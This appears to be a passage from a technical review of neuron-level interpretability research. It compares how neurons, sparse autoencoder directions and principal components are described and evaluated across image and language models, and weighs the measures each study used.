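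Even this may be too high, because the right answer is the best match for the text out of 50 parts, while the other four descriptions were not selected for matching it. The judge could pick the right answer because it resembles the subject of the text, whether or not that subject made the neuron fire. A fairer control would find an unrelated neuron's best-matching part in the same way and measure how often the judge picks it. The SAE baseline presumably benefited from the same selection, so ROTATE's lead over it is better evidence than the scores alone.

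The test is close to a measure of recall, within a very narrow range. It uses the top 1,000 activations from two million tokens, which is the top 0.05%, a tenth of what the 2017 threshold keeps. It ignores weak activations and inputs that don't activate the neuron. The faithfulness test does include texts that shouldn't activate the neuron, but those texts don't fit the description, so they can't show that it is too broad. Showing that would require texts that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. Some of the 40 fitting texts may be of this kind, but the test can miss them because it compares only averages.

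Avrahamy and colleagues also found that removing a single part from a neuron's weights almost eliminated its response to the texts they had assigned to that part and barely changed its response to the others. Some of this follows from the arithmetic, because removing a part v from the weights w lowers the response to an input x by (w·v)(v·x), and they had assigned each text to the part with the largest v·x. If w·v is 0.8, the response falls by 4 for an input with a v·x of 5 and by 0.4 for one with a v·x of 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that the parts separate the neuron's top inputs cleanly, but it doesn't test the descriptions.

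The ROTATE paper compared whole descriptions by merging the parts into a longer text for each of 150 Llama neurons and having a judge choose between that text and an existing description. Against the strongest method based on activating texts, ROTATE won 63–69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation. Against a simpler method, it roughly tied on the top 100. This suggests that weights reveal things the very strongest examples don't. But the judge saw only activating texts, which favours broad descriptions, and a summary of 50 parts is likely to be broad. Even texts at rank 500 are among the strongest activations in a large collection.

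### Choosing a different component

A neuron that needs five descriptions may be the wrong component to describe. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the main alternative, because each of their directions ideally stands for one concept.

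Comparing such sets requires a measure of how much of a layer they account for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed one in 2020, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Each concept is a direction in a layer's activation space, and its score for an input is how far the layer's activations point that way. A learned function turns the concept scores back into activations, and the rest of the network makes its prediction from those. The completeness of the set is

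(accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance),

using the learned function that gives the highest accuracy. If the network is right 80% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the concept scores allow 66%, completeness is 56/70, or 0.8.

This measure differs from recall because it scores a set of concepts for a whole layer rather than one explanation of one unit. It also ignores activity that doesn't help the network answer correctly, so a set could have a completeness of 1 and still leave much of the layer's activity undescribed. Any set with as many independent directions as the layer has neurons will score 1, because nothing is lost. This is true of all the neurons together and of the same number of random directions, so the measure is informative only for small sets.

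Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared small sets of the most important neurons in AlexNet with small sets of the most important principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The principal components did better on two measures of completeness and in a user study.

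No set of directions captures more variation than the same number of principal components, so neurons could not have done better on that measure. Dey and colleagues also report two more informative results: the principal components strongly affect what the network does, and people found them significantly more interpretable than neurons.

This result can be reconciled with Bau and colleagues' 2017 finding that random rotations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer destroyed 80% of its unique detectors. Neurons may match concepts better than random directions do, while a few carefully chosen directions, such as principal components, match them better still. The studies also used different measures. Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts over the whole layer, which rewards having many specialised units, while Dey and colleagues looked at the most important few.

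The methods for explaining a unit don't depend on this choice. A principal component gives one number per position, so a search can find a formula for it just as it does for a channel. But it has a positive and a negative end, which would need separate activation ranges.

### New evidence for neurons

In several 2026 studies of language models, researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a task. The task was to continue a phrase like "The parents" with a verb that agrees with it, "are" rather than "is". To test a circuit, they set components to their average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb.

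They call a circuit faithful if it preserves the preference when everything else is set to its average. Their "completeness" is the share of the preference that remains when only the circuit is set to its average, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model prefers the correct verb by 5 points, and by 0 when every component is set to its average. If the preference is 4.8 points with only the circuit intact and 0.3 points with only the circuit averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.96 and its completeness is 0.06.

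About 200 neurons in a Llama model were enough for near-perfect results on both measures, roughly as few as with SAE directions. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons favoured SAEs because they used the MLP's outputs, which are weighted sums of neuron activations, instead of the activations themselves. Using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of choosing neurons closed the remaining gap. Similarly, mixing the units in the AlexNet rotation experiment hid their structure.

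Neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to describe. A neuron might help with verb agreement in one text and do something unrelated in another. Cammarata addressed this possibility in an October 2026 essay labelled a working hypothesis. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

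The essay also revisits image networks. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The cat-and-car neuron turns out to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other odd mixtures build up during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

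The formula "iy OR do-it-yourself" would accurately describe the neuron in the last example, but the two concepts would look unrelated to a reader who didn't know how one led to the other.

The 90% figure depends on choices that Cammarata discusses, such as what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include. Weak activations are usually responses to related things. The Titanic neuron, for instance, also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90%, since a person could know what every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons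 work together.

### Strong activations and single outputs

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token through a few selected MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the selected experts raised the model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have a single computational role, or one that matters far more than the others, though some are truly polysemantic. Their descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage.

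That accuracy is for telling activating passages from random text, which is fairly easy because random text seldom contains near misses, such as a different ship for the Titanic neuron. Tigges and colleagues also had a model simulate a neuron's strong activations from its description, and this undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This test is harder because the simulation has to get both the timing and the strength of the activations right.

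The 2.9% isn't directly comparable with La Rosa and colleagues' finding that masking even the weakest of five activation ranges changed 9.7% of an image network's predictions, so it may weaken the case for explaining weak activations less than it seems to. La Rosa and colleagues defined "weak" relative to the same unit's other activations, while Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with each other on the same token. The experiments also used different measures, since one reports a rise in loss and the other a share of changed predictions.

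Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The top 3% alone includes six times as many activations as the top 0.5% that Network Dissection keeps. Their results therefore support ignoring the middle of the range, but not using a threshold as strict as the traditional 0.5%.

Their figure also comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons kept per token rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have many more neurons. Explaining a single prediction completely would therefore take more descriptions in a larger model, even if each neuron were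 simple.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on a text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

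In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a share of occasions, not of neurons, so a neuron that serves different purposes in different texts would not add to it. They still make a good case that the length of a description depends on whether it covers the neuron's inputs or its output. "Password crackers OR Gospels" correctly describes the inputs, and the shorter "adds John" correctly describes the output. The output description doesn't help predict when the neuron will fire, so it can't simply replace the input description.

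Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons chosen in this way detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Why image networks seemed messier

Mu and Andreas had judged 31% of ResNet-18 units to be polysemantic, and La Rosa and colleagues about 85%. Their counting methods differ from Cammarata's in several ways.

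The first concerns how much one unrelated concept matters. Mu and Andreas could count a unit as polysemantic if one concept out of ten was unrelated to the others, and La Rosa and colleagues were stricter. Cammarata's audit focuses on strong activations and treats offshoots as part of a unit's job, so the same unit could pass as having "one main job".

Separating positive from negative activations helps explain the low count in Qwen3, but it can't explain the high count in ResNet-18, because that layer ends in a ReLU and its units have only a positive pole. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons would still need two descriptions, one per pole.

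Missing concepts probably inflated the image counts too. Broden has no concept for a V shape, so a search would describe the cat-and-car neuron as "cat OR car", and a person reading the formula would call it polysemantic. Mu and Andreas caught some of these cases, such as the vertical-rails unit, by looking at the pictures, but they may have missed others where the common feature was harder to see. But people are good at finding something in common between almost any two pictures, so a proposed V shape needs its own test, such as showing the neuron other V-shaped objects.

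The remaining difference may be a real one between networks. The retrained InceptionV1 suggests that architecture matters a lot, and ResNet-18 is a small network from 2015. None of these studies applied the same criteria to both kinds of network. To separate the effect of the network from the effect of the counting, one could run the five-range search on the original and retrained versions of InceptionV1, with raters who don't know which version a unit comes from.
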